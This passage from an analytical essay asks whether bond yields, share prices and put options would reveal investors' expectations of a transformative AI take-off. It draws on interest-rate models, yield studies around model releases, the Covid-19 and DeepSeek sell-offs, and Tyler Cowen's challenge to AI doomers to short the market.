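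Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. The interest rate is then 1% + 2% = 3% if growth is 2%, and 31% if growth is 30%. In the data they use, real rates never went above 5%.

For example, a household that spends $100 this year and expects to spend $130 next year will value an extra dollar next year only as much as about 77 cents this year, because it will be richer by then. It will lend only if the interest makes up the difference, and it will want to borrow at any lower rate. When nearly everyone is in this position, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so the rate rises until borrowing and lending balance.

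The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, through ρ. Suppose a household thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and the market rate is 0%. If it borrows $10, it expects to repay $5 on average, so it should keep borrowing until the rate reaches 100%. By the same reasoning, a 5% chance of extinction within a year would justify a rate of about 5.3%.

People save more to prepare for a disaster that would leave them alive but poor, and Chow and colleagues accept that the risk of such disasters probably lowers interest rates. Their argument therefore depends on investors fearing extinction in particular, since someone who mainly fears losing a job to AI would have a reason to save.

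The historical evidence on growth is decent but covers a narrow range of growth rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The academic version adds forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar link. But the data points overlap heavily, and no country in the sample has grown at close to 30% a year.

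There is almost no evidence on how people respond to the risk of extinction, so the essay relies on how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had strong reasons to believe what they learned, and a forecast of AI doom is much less convincing than a medical test.

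### What the model gives at thirty years

Chow and colleagues use Cotra's forecasts to turn AI timelines into an interest rate. In those forecasts, the chance of transformative AI is 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. Chow and colleagues assume that the economy grows at 1.8% until transformative AI arrives. They then assume a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%.

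The model gives a thirty-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The actual rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The paper acknowledges that such a simple model tends to give rates that are too high, so it puts more weight on the gap of about three points between the model's two figures.

A short calculation explains most of that gap. Cotra's yearly figures leave about a 37% chance of reaching the end of 2052 without transformative AI. If a bond's final payment is useless in the other 63% of cases, buyers will pay only 37% as much for the bond, which raises the thirty-year interest rate from 2.8% to 6.3%. This matches the model's result when transformative AI is always fatal. When it is always beneficial, the model gives 5.8%, because the payment is worth almost nothing to someone whose income has grown by 30% a year for a decade or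 two. The thirty-year rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI to be beneficial or fatal.

The result depends much more on timelines:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecasts) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

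A 13-point rise would be obvious, but a half-point rise would be easy to miss, since the rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, from −0.4% to 1.6%. According to the paper, inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy explained that rise much better than AI did. The test is therefore good at detecting a widespread belief in very short timelines, but poor at telling a 10% chance from no chance.

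Shorter-term rates would react more strongly to a take-off that investors thought was imminent. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that 30% growth starts immediately, and otherwise expect 1.8% growth forever. With the same values of ρ and σ, the one-year rate rises from 2.8% to about 15%, while the thirty-year rate rises only to about 5%. Halperin would look at one-, five-, ten- and thirty-year rates together.

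Long-term real interest rates have risen in the latest figures, but not dramatically. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In another interview, Justified Posteriors' *Basil Halperin*, he put the thirty-year rate at 2.6% and the ten-year rate at 1.8%, and described the ten-year rate as normal for the past 25 years.

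The 2.75% rate is hard to interpret as evidence about AI. It is almost exactly the model's rate for a world in which transformative AI is impossible, but it is also 1.15 points higher than at the end of 2022, about the rise the model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains most of the increase since the pandemic, and that borrowing by AI companies, such as a Meta bond of about $27 billion, is probably raising rates too. These companies are borrowing to build data centres, which they might do even if growth never went above 5%.

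Halperin told the Mercatus Center that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. He thinks current rates are evidence only against the extreme scenario, in which growth soon exceeds 10% or 30%.

### Shorting bonds and borrowing to spend

Chow and colleagues suggest that people who think the market is wrong could either bet that rates will rise or borrow while rates are low and spend the money now. Only the bet depends on when other people change their minds.

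When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new bonds pay more. A bond's duration, measured in years, is roughly the percentage of its value it loses when rates rise by one percentage point. If rates rise by three points, a fund with a duration of 20 years therefore loses about 20 × 3 = 60%, and someone with a $10,000 short position in it gains about $6,000. The rule overstates the loss when rates rise a lot. If the yield on a single payment due in twenty years rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, the payment's price falls by about 44% rather than 60%.

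The short seller needs this to happen within the usable window, which lasts only three weeks for investors in timeline B. While waiting, the seller pays interest to the bonds' lender, and a temporary fall in rates could force them to close the position at a loss.

Even a profit from shorting the fund would be weak evidence about AI. If the fund's yields had risen by 1.15 points since the end of 2022, its price would have fallen by about 23%. Someone who shorted it because of AI could have made money, before costs, from a rise in yields that Halperin attributes mainly to causes other than AI.

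Borrowing avoids the problem of the window. Someone who borrows money in 2027 and repays it in 2040 can spend it in 2027, whether or not the market ever notices a take-off. If everyone is dead or very rich by 2040, the repayment will hardly matter. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could use such loans to pay for AI safety work, an approach they call "impatient philanthropy".

Such loans are hard to get because few lenders will lend a large sum without security, for the borrower to spend or give away, and wait fifteen years for most of it back. A thirty-year mortgage comes closer, but the borrower has to put up a house as security. Borrowing also does not settle the argument, since nothing happens before 2040 to show who was right. Borrowers who are wrong still have to repay the money.

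### The passage on foom risk

The essay briefly discusses "foom risk", the possibility that an unaligned AI destroys humanity overnight, before the market can correct itself. Chow and colleagues accept that this could be a reason not to short bonds. But they argue that anyone who gives this reason must believe both that take-off will be sudden, as Yudkowsky describes, and that the market is very bad at using information.

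These two beliefs are more closely linked than the passage suggests. In Li and colleagues' doubling example, even an ideal observer has less than two months left after recognising an explosion. Investors see less than that observer, and even an efficient market may not reflect what companies keep secret. The faster and more secret the take-off is, the more efficient a market could be and still fail to price it in.

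The paper cites a story about the economist Armen Alchian as evidence that markets notice hidden facts. After the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although nobody had said publicly that the bombs used lithium. Alchian, who worked at the RAND think tank, identified the material from share prices alone. However, people who bought lithium shares in 1954 could sell them in 1955 and spend the money, which might not be possible for investors who bet on a fast AI take-off.

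Several critics made this difference their main objection. On the essay's forum page, *AGI and the EMH*, one reader wrote that markets gather information well when the first person to realise something can get rich from it. An investor who foresees a take-off can stop saving and go on holiday, but the reader considered that a much smaller reward than a billion dollars. Shorting bonds could make a lot of money, but only if other investors change their minds early enough. The reader concluded that the trade is a bet on when other investors recognise that a take-off is coming, not on when AI arrives.

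Working backwards from the end point strengthens the objection. A security that pays $100 the day after the end point is useless to whoever owns it on the last day, because they can't use the money, so nobody should buy it the day before. Knowing that, nobody should buy it two days before, and so on back to the present. The security is therefore worthless today, even if everyone is certain it will pay. The same argument applies to a short position unless a large part of the market comes to believe in the take-off while there is still time to spend the gains.

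Professional traders have even less reason to make the bet, because they may lose their jobs if they wrongly predict the end of the world and would get no bonus if they were right. A reader of *AGI and the EMH* said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money, so anyone who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

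A few worried rich people also cannot move the interest rate by spending more, because the rate balances saving and borrowing across the whole economy. Critics estimate that something like tens of millions of people would have to save less before it changed much. On this view, the rate reflects the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

Another reader objected that market prices combine the thoughts of traders, and traders had never thought about transformative AI and interest rates at all. Others replied that traders have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities they are ignoring. One suggested as a compromise that some investors may have an estimate for the next five or ten years, but almost nobody has one for thirty. That seems plausible for early 2023, but by the end of 2026 it is much harder to believe that bond investors have never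 considered AI.

A supporter of the essay called the argument about short windows tortured, finding it strange to imagine a world in which artists are storming parliament, accountants are out of work and a foom is around the corner, but the few traders needed to move prices have not noticed. That would be strange, but such a world is already having a slow take-off, or at least a very visible one, whereas in a fast take-off most accountants still have jobs a few months before the end.

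A short sale is also a kind of loan. The seller receives cash for borrowed bonds today and never has to return the bonds if the world ends. The seller can therefore gain even if bond prices never come to reflect the risk, provided the cash can be spent in the meantime. Usually it can't, because the broker keeps it as security and asks for more on top.

Who sets the rate is also unsettled. Halperin told the hosts of Justified Posteriors that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, who is usually well informed. Moments later he described asset prices as something like an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose investors with 1% of all wealth think the thirty-year rate should be 13 points higher, and everyone else thinks it is correct. The rate could rise by most of the 13 points if that well-informed minority sets the price, but it would rise by only 0.13 points, too little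 to notice, if the rate is a weighted average.

Chow and colleagues write that their argument does not depend on the speed of take-off. This is true of the formula, since investors who expect to be rich or dead in ten years should save less however sudden the take-off is. But speed affects when investors start to expect take-off, and whether those who expect it first can profit. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence against a slow take-off in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against a fast one, because the early stages of a slow take-off would give investors a warning and time to spend their gains.

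### Whether rates lead or lag

In 2026 Halperin argued about timing with Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, the economists who host *Justified Posteriors*. Halperin called the interest rate a leading indicator because it depends on the growth people expect. Wages, by comparison, would fall only after the technology existed.

Fradkin thought interest rates were a late indicator. He could not imagine investors expecting 30% growth before other statistics made it obvious, such as spending on data centres and energy reaching 5% or 10% of the economy. Benzell added that by the time interest rates went up, people who read Halperin's paper would already be convinced that AGI was coming. Halperin replied that this depends on how efficient markets are.

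Both sides can be right, because they compare the rate with different things. The rate should rise before output does, but it may lag behind the evidence because it cannot rise until investors believe in the take-off. Of the four dates, it tracks the one when markets recognise the take-off, which could be months after insiders do. Anyone testing a forecast of fast take-off would want an answer sooner than that.

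Benzell also asked how much a higher rate would change Halperin's forecast. Halperin said a rise of one more percentage point would surprise and interest him, and a rate above 10% would mean "growth is going bananas". But he would not convert a market rate into a probability of transformative AI. He uses the rate as a sanity check and bases his timelines more on other evidence, such as the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

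### What yields did around thirty model releases

If investors care about transformative AI, news about it should move bond yields. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying the bond today and holding it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields changed when companies released major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

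By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, impressive new models should have raised yields. Instead, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. The declines began ten to fifteen trading days before a model's release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access.

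Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about the pace of AI from bad news, using forecasts collected on the website Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

To test whether this could be luck, they also measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The table shows how likely a result at least as extreme would be by chance, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

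| Releases | 15 trading days on each side | 30 trading days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 with good news for AI progress | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 with bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The good-news result is fairly convincing. It also holds after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, or after dropping any single release, though it can lose statistical significance without particular pairs or trios of releases. A different test, which shifts the yield data in time, gives 3% for the shorter window and 12% for the longer one, so the claim that the falls last for weeks is less certain. Somewhat oddly, neither the main US share index nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, moved clearly around the same dates.

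The falls in yields are large enough to matter to someone betting on higher rates. If yields fall by 0.1 percentage points, a fund with a duration of 20 years gains about 2%, and someone shorting the fund loses that much because AI progress was faster than expected. Long-term rates still rose over the whole period, so the short seller may have lost money on AI news and made it back when rates rose for other reasons.

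Economists have disagreed about what the result implies about investors' beliefs. The economics blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the title question in its post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The post quotes the abstract of an earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and attributed the falls to lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They now think investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI would not otherwise move government bond prices.

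The simplest model, which underlies the Ramsey rule, gives numbers that are hard to believe. The average release would have to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lower the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. It would be very strange if three years of rapid AI progress had persuaded investors that the economy would almost stop growing.

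Andrews and Farboodi also show that a falling chance of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation. Payments from ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be equally useless in either case, so a change in the chance of either should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio did change for longer maturities.

### Models in which AI lowers rates

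It may be a mistake to treat everyone as one average household, as the simple model does. In a 2026 paper, the economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which some people own risky assets, such as shares, and benefit from AI, while others depend more on wages. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth in his model rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

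The Ramsey rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a worker expects AI to reduce their spending by 2% a year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, that worker would lend at 1% − 2% = −1%, because they badly need savings for later. If workers like this set the price of safe bonds, rates can fall while the economy booms. The rate stays low only if something, such as credit limits or the fear that AI shares will crash, stops the owners of those shares from borrowing heavily at it.

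Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their essay. They argued that wealthy people have more influence on prices, so those who got rich from AI would still push rates up, and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. Maresca's result shows that a very large acceleration is compatible with low rates, though it doesn't directly refute their argument because 11% growth is far below 30%.

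Maresca had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that model, households try to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives because wealth will have a strategic value afterwards. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% normally. Since Maresca's two models predict opposite changes in rates from the same event, an investor should not be very confident of the direction.

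Other explanations for the falling yields don't require anyone to expect to be poorer. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy households richer. These households save most of the gain, and the extra savings push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest instead that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall when there is good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern of this kind.

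In Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, the fear is that a burst of AI progress will take away investors' own income, and they buy AI shares as protection. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the same fear could lead them to buy safe bonds, which would lower yields. (Chen wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest.)

The Ramsey rule may also treat growth too simply. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gives people more of what they already buy, a household with ten times its present income has little use for another dollar. But if AI also creates things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years, the household may still want that dollar badly and keep saving for such things. Andrews and Farboodi list models with a growing variety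 of goods among those in which interest rates need not rise.

None of this explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases were not bad news. They checked another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose by 1.3 percentage points on average around the good-news releases, and it still rose by 0.5 points around the others.

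Economists therefore disagree about the direction of the trade as well as its timing. Suppose someone shorts a bond fund with a duration of 20 years because they expect a take-off, and the public comes to agree well before the end point. If Chow and colleagues are right and rates rise by three percentage points, the short seller gains around half the value of the position. If Maresca's 2026 model is right and yields fall by half a percentage point, the short seller loses about 10%, even though they were right about AI and had plenty of time to collect. Borrowing to spend could be worse, because the loan would come due just after AI had cut the borrower's wages.

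## How late markets noticed Covid-19 and DeepSeek

The sudden falls in share prices over Covid-19 and DeepSeek are a better guide than interest rates to how fast investors would react to a take-off, because the news behind each fall had been public for some time before most investors sold. Interest rates are little help, since economists disagree about which way they should move.

### From Wuhan to the crash

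The World Health Organization's timeline includes the first official report, a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of viral pneumonia, which the organization's China office picked up on 31 December 2019. On 20 January 2020 Chinese authorities confirmed that the virus passed between people, and three days later they locked Wuhan down. *ESG Performance and Stock Price Volatility in Public Health Crisis* reports that Chinese shares fell sharply when trading resumed on 3 February after the Lunar New Year break.

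American shares kept rising until 19 February, when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed at a record 3,386. That was 50 days after the first report and 27 days after the lockdown. The index then fell nearly 34%, to 2,237 on 23 March. Choe, Veiga and Troise (2020), in *S&P 500 hits a new record, erasing last of pandemic losses*, call this the quickest bear market on record. By 18 August the index had recovered to a new record close of 3,390, while millions of Americans were still receiving unemployment benefits.

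Some investors had reacted much earlier. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) found that shares in US companies with more trade or suppliers in China did worse than those of similar companies from January onwards. In a shorter article, they add that about half of the effect of having Chinese suppliers, measured up to 21 February, had appeared in the first part of January. So investors knew about the virus but priced it as a problem for companies that did business with China. Investors could make a similar mistake about AI by treating the start of a take-off as just a good year for chipmakers.

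### Why the fall came so late

One defence of investors is that they were sensibly waiting to see whether the virus would spread outside China. Earlier outbreaks such as SARS and MERS had not become global disasters, so a careful person could have expected this one to fade too. Friday 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Italy locked down almost 50,000 people on Sunday 23 February, and heavy selling began the next morning.

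This explains the timing of the first big fall quite well, but not how the price of insurance against further falls moved. The VIX is an index that uses option prices to measure how much traders expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month. Traders can buy VIX futures, which gain if the index ends up above the price they paid. Cheng (2020), in *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared the prices of these futures with forecasts of the VIX from a standard statistical model that used only data available at the time.

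On 2 March the VIX was 33, and a contract expiring on 18 March cost 26, while the model's forecast for that date was 30. The contract would normally have cost more than the forecast, because buyers pay extra for protection against a crash. On 12 March, a day after WHO declared a pandemic, the contract cost 58 and the forecast was 65. Someone who bought the April contract at the end of February would have seen its price double within a month.

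This is better evidence of a mistake than the record high of 19 February, because it doesn't depend on what a reasonable person should have believed about a new virus. Cheng had published the method in 2019, and it showed the same pattern before the worst of the 2008 crisis. The evidence also suggests that investors recognise danger gradually, since they were still underestimating it two weeks after they had started to panic.

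### Wei Dai's put options

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on LessWrong, bet on a crash before it started and described the trade as it unfolded in *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020). He expected governments to act too late, because every recent alarm had been false and they would fear overreacting. He later suggested that traders were so calm because their only close historical parallel was the 1918 flu, when share prices had not fallen much, although wartime censors had played down that pandemic and workers had stayed in the factories.

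Around 10 February, Dai bought put options that would pay if the S&P 500 was below 3,000 on 17 April. That level was about 11% below the record the index would soon set. The market kept rising, and at one point the options had lost 40% of their value. After the market began to fall, they were worth eight times what he had paid. Dai inferred that traders had put the chance of things getting this bad at less than one in eight, since otherwise the options would have cost more.

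The options eventually rose 2,600%, and a second set, which needed a deeper fall to pay out, rose 5,200%. But Dai sold too few of them near the market's bottom. On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced new support for lending to large companies, and the S&P 500 rose more than 9% the next day. A $2 trillion relief law followed on 27 March. Dai had exchanged many of his options for ones that expired later, and these became almost worthless. He lost about 80% of his paper profits and ended up with a gain of about ten times his original stake.

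Dai considered the result strong evidence against the efficient market hypothesis, at least for himself, but accepted that other people should discount it. We hear about his trade because it worked, and people who lost money on puts when Ebola didn't spread are less likely to post about it. He also attributed much of the gain to luck. Options had been unusually cheap, Russia and Saudi Arabia fell out over oil production, and American health agencies bungled testing. Dai's father was born in Wuhan, and Dai had visited several times, so he may have taken the early news more seriously than most investors.

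According to the economics site Econlib, Yudkowsky had long believed in the efficient market hypothesis, but by mid-March he was wondering whether it fails for some kinds of unusual event. He made some money by investing on 23 March, the day the market reached its low.

A critic of Chow and colleagues' essay used Dai's trade to argue that knowing about an event early is different from knowing what prices will do. Dai needed to foresee little more than that people would expect bigger swings in share prices, which makes put options more valuable, and this was almost certain once they noticed the pandemic. But the critic didn't think anyone had predicted the whole sequence of a crash, an even steeper recovery and then high inflation. Someone who foresaw the pandemic in January 2020 and bet on long-term interest rates would have had to guess how central banks would respond, and then how people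 would react to that response.

I find this persuasive as a criticism of betting on interest rates. A take-off would probably make share prices swing more, whoever gained from it, so a bet like Dai's needs less guesswork. It would still have to pay out within the usable window.

### Nvidia's record loss

DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, announced its V3 model on 26 December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which assumes that the 2.788 million hours of chip time were rented at $2 an hour. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it.

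The largest falls came a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's shares dropped 16.86%, erasing $589 billion of market value, which *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) describes as the largest one-day loss by any company in history. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* adds that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips.

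Nvidia recovered more than a third of the loss the next day. It had been worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

There are two main explanations for the week's delay. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that machine-learning specialists paid attention to R1 immediately, while public attention peaked on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. On this account, investors reacted when the news became widely known. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also calls the reaction delayed, but notes that usage figures for the app and outside analyses of the model had come out in the meantime. Investors may therefore have been waiting for someone to check the claims of a company few of them knew.

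Both explanations are plausible, and the dates alone aren't enough to choose between them. It's harder to argue that the training cost was news, since it had been public for a month. But V3 hadn't shown that a company with such low costs could match OpenAI's best reasoning models, so seven days seems a fairer measure of the delay than 32.

The recovery makes it unclear whether investors were late at all. Nvidia called R1 a good example of "test-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power while working on an answer. If reasoning models became cheaper and more popular, people might use them so much that demand for chips would rise. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this argument, but AI companies did keep building data centres. If the argument was right, investors were right to do nothing in the week after R1's release, and the fall on 27 January was an overreaction. But the recovery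 could have had other causes, so it doesn't show whether investors were late.

The Covid recovery is different because the pandemic was a disaster, but government money rescued share prices anyway. In both episodes, someone could be right about the news and still lose most of their profit by waiting too long to sell. DeepSeek also shows how progress in AI can hurt people who bet on it. Investors who expected AI to improve quickly and therefore bought shares in the leading maker of AI chips lost a sixth of their money in a day.

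### The lags compared

The table shows the number of days from each signal to the first day of heavy selling. The last column shows the time from that day until prices began to recover. Someone who had bet on the fall had that long to sell near the best price.

| Signal | Heavy selling | Lag | Time to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report from Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | 24 February 2020 | 55 days | Four weeks |
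| Spread between people confirmed, 20 January 2020 | 24 February 2020 | 35 days | Four weeks |
| DeepSeek V3 released, 26 December 2024 | 27 January 2025 | 32 days | One day |
| DeepSeek R1 released, 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 7 days | One day |

US exchanges stayed open throughout both episodes, brokers paid the traders who had bet correctly, and money won in March 2020 could still be spent in 2021. Markets might no longer work after a take-off, so how long they took to react would matter much more.

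Investors took 55 days to react to the first report from Wuhan. If they reacted as slowly to a two-year take-off, they would still have about 22 months to sell, collect and spend. In a 60-day take-off, the same lag would leave them five days, a 35-day lag would leave 25, and a seven-day lag would leave 53.

Even those figures are generous, because prices need time to move after investors start to react. If the pandemic had been a two-month take-off that began with the first report, it would have ended on 29 February 2020. Heavy selling had started only on Monday 24 February, and WHO did not declare a pandemic until 11 March. Dai's options were already valuable by the end of February, but the market was still more than three weeks from its low. Someone who held Chinese shares would also have been unable to sell them for eleven of the 60 days, because the market was closed between the Wuhan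 lockdown and 3 February.

A fixed lag also matters more late in a take-off, when software quality doubles faster. In Chan and colleagues' example, a 55-day lag covers less than half of the first doubling. If the signal comes at the start of the ninth doubling, which takes about 16 days, about six doublings happen during the lag.

Investors may react faster to a kind of shock they have seen before. They had already seen a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, upset the market when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* classes the response to Kimi K3 as immediate. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, although other news may have contributed. Ramelli and Wagner likewise cite research which found that share prices reacted faster and more strongly to Covid in countries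 that had suffered more from SARS. Investors have never seen a take-off, so their first reaction to one may be more like their reaction to Covid in January 2020 than their reaction to Kimi K3.

Investors might also get evidence of an AI take-off later than they did in these two cases. Wuhan's health commission published its notice and DeepSeek released R1 publicly, so both lags began with public information. If an AI company kept its results secret for the first five weeks of a 60-day take-off, and investors then took a week to react, they would have 18 days left.

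## Tyler Cowen's challenge to bet on a market crash

Dai's put options paid off because other investors came to share his view while he could still spend the money. Cowen thinks people who expect an AI catastrophe should make the same kind of bet, and that those who decline probably don't fully believe their predictions.

He set out the challenge in October 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Cowen admired how readily they master subjects from bed nets to asteroids, but said he had never met one who understood finance equally well. When he asked whether they had considered being short the market, he kept hearing answers he thought were wrong. He listed ten, which fall into groups according to what they assume:

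| Assumption | Answers Cowen rejected |
|---|---|
| No usable window | The world may end too suddenly for anyone to collect, since an AGI has reason to deceive us |
| Unknown date | I don't know when the world will end |
| Prices rise until the end | If the world doesn't end, things will be great |
| Money loses its value | If the world is ending, what do I need money for? |
| AI shares are a better bet | My friends and I have already made a lot from Nvidia; I can earn far more by holding Nvidia than by shorting |
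| Other | Why should I have to gamble? I don't know how to short, and amateurs shouldn't. Did the stock market predict Hitler? I don't buy shares anyway |

Cowen left his readers to work out most of the refutations, but he answered the complaint about gambling by saying that a bet that pays out in a disaster is a hedge for someone who already expects one. The amateurs are right that ordinary short selling risks unlimited losses, but buying a put avoids that risk.

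Cowen also found it odd that nobody planned to wait until AI was good enough to explain how to short the market, since an AI that could destroy humanity should be able to do that. But the AI's advice would help only if a profitable trade existed.

In August 2026 Cowen made the proposal more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He said people who worry about AI should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are well "out of the money", which pay only if prices fall a long way, and keep the rest of their savings in shares. If nothing happens, they can think of the premiums as the price of insurance they didn't need. He argued that most bad scenarios include "intermediate points" of great worry, when a buyer could cash in the puts well before everyone died.

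### How believers could know what investors don't

At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, many people who expected an AI catastrophe told Cowen that it would come as a complete surprise. He replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that if market prices won't fall even partly in advance, nothing that happens before the catastrophe will persuade even a few more investors. He concluded that the believers were predicting that their own ideas would stop spreading, and asked why they hold the view now if another twenty years of evidence and argument would persuade nobody else.

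Cowen returned to the question in a second post of August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*. Someone on Twitter had written that by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover, AIs will already control all the infrastructure. Cowen pointed out that the writer was a human who was already worried. He asked how believers could be so well informed today about an end that is supposed to be so sudden and hidden. He called the position absurd, though not strictly self-contradictory.

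Cowen's challenge is a good reply to anyone who says that nobody will notice anything. It works less well against Yudkowsky's version of foom. Someone who trusts a theory of AI take-off can expect one without expecting much new public evidence beforehand, just as Fermi expected a chain reaction in his uranium pile. Believers have a much weaker theory than Fermi's, so they should be less confident than he was, but that doesn't give them a reason to expect share prices to fall in time for a bet to pay off.

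The argument for AI risk could also spread without lowering share prices, although Cowen assumes that persuaded investors will sell. Suppose an investor comes to believe there is a 20% chance that everyone dies next year. That risk is no reason to move from shares into cash, because both would be worthless if everyone died. If AI makes companies far more profitable in the other 80% of cases, the investor should buy more shares. Some people might instead sell shares to spend the money while they can, so prices overall could rise or fall.

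Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees with Cowen that people who refuse to bet must believe both that they are right and that they can't convince anyone else. He thinks that anyone who expects a catastrophe slower than an almost instant foom should keep buying long-dated puts. He at first thought that people who expect an almost instant foom could bet on it too, but he changed his mind, and he calls their belief unfalsifiable.

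Whether Cowen's intermediate points exist therefore depends largely on how long the take-off lasts. Investors have three years to sell a put in timeline A but only three weeks in timeline B, and if the take-off were slightly faster than in B, they would have no time at all. Cowen assumed a slow take-off when he suggested in 2024 that believers could send their profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years before the world ends.

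### Prices that rise until the end

The science writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a serious risk that AI kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen responds by suggesting holding both shares and puts. The shares would gain in a boom, but the puts would help with a catastrophe only if prices fell before it happened.

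*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts part of an essay from the blog Model Thinking. The essay uses a formal model in which an investor chooses between a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky non-AI share. A higher chance of doom makes the investor care less about the future but doesn't change the best mix of the three, because doom would make them all worthless. If the two shares tend to move in opposite directions and both return more than the bond on average, the investor should own some of each.

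The model assumes that average returns and risks stay the same over time. That rules out a crash shortly before extinction, which is what Cowen wants people to bet on. The model is a good reply to the idea that fear of extinction is by itself a reason to sell shares, but it can't show that put options are a bad purchase for someone who expects a crash first.

In his second August post, Cowen also answered the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had raised several objections that Cowen recognised from his own comments section. One was that it is hard to know which shares to short. Cowen replied that if this is a big problem, the risk can't be very systemic.

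Cowen's reply overlooks that a take-off could be systemic and still leave the market as a whole unchanged. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of a share index. If their shares double and all the others fall by 40%, the index rises from 100 to 102. A put on the index would then pay nothing, even though most companies had lost 40% of their value. The buyer would have needed puts on the companies that fell, so Wiblin's objection has some merit.

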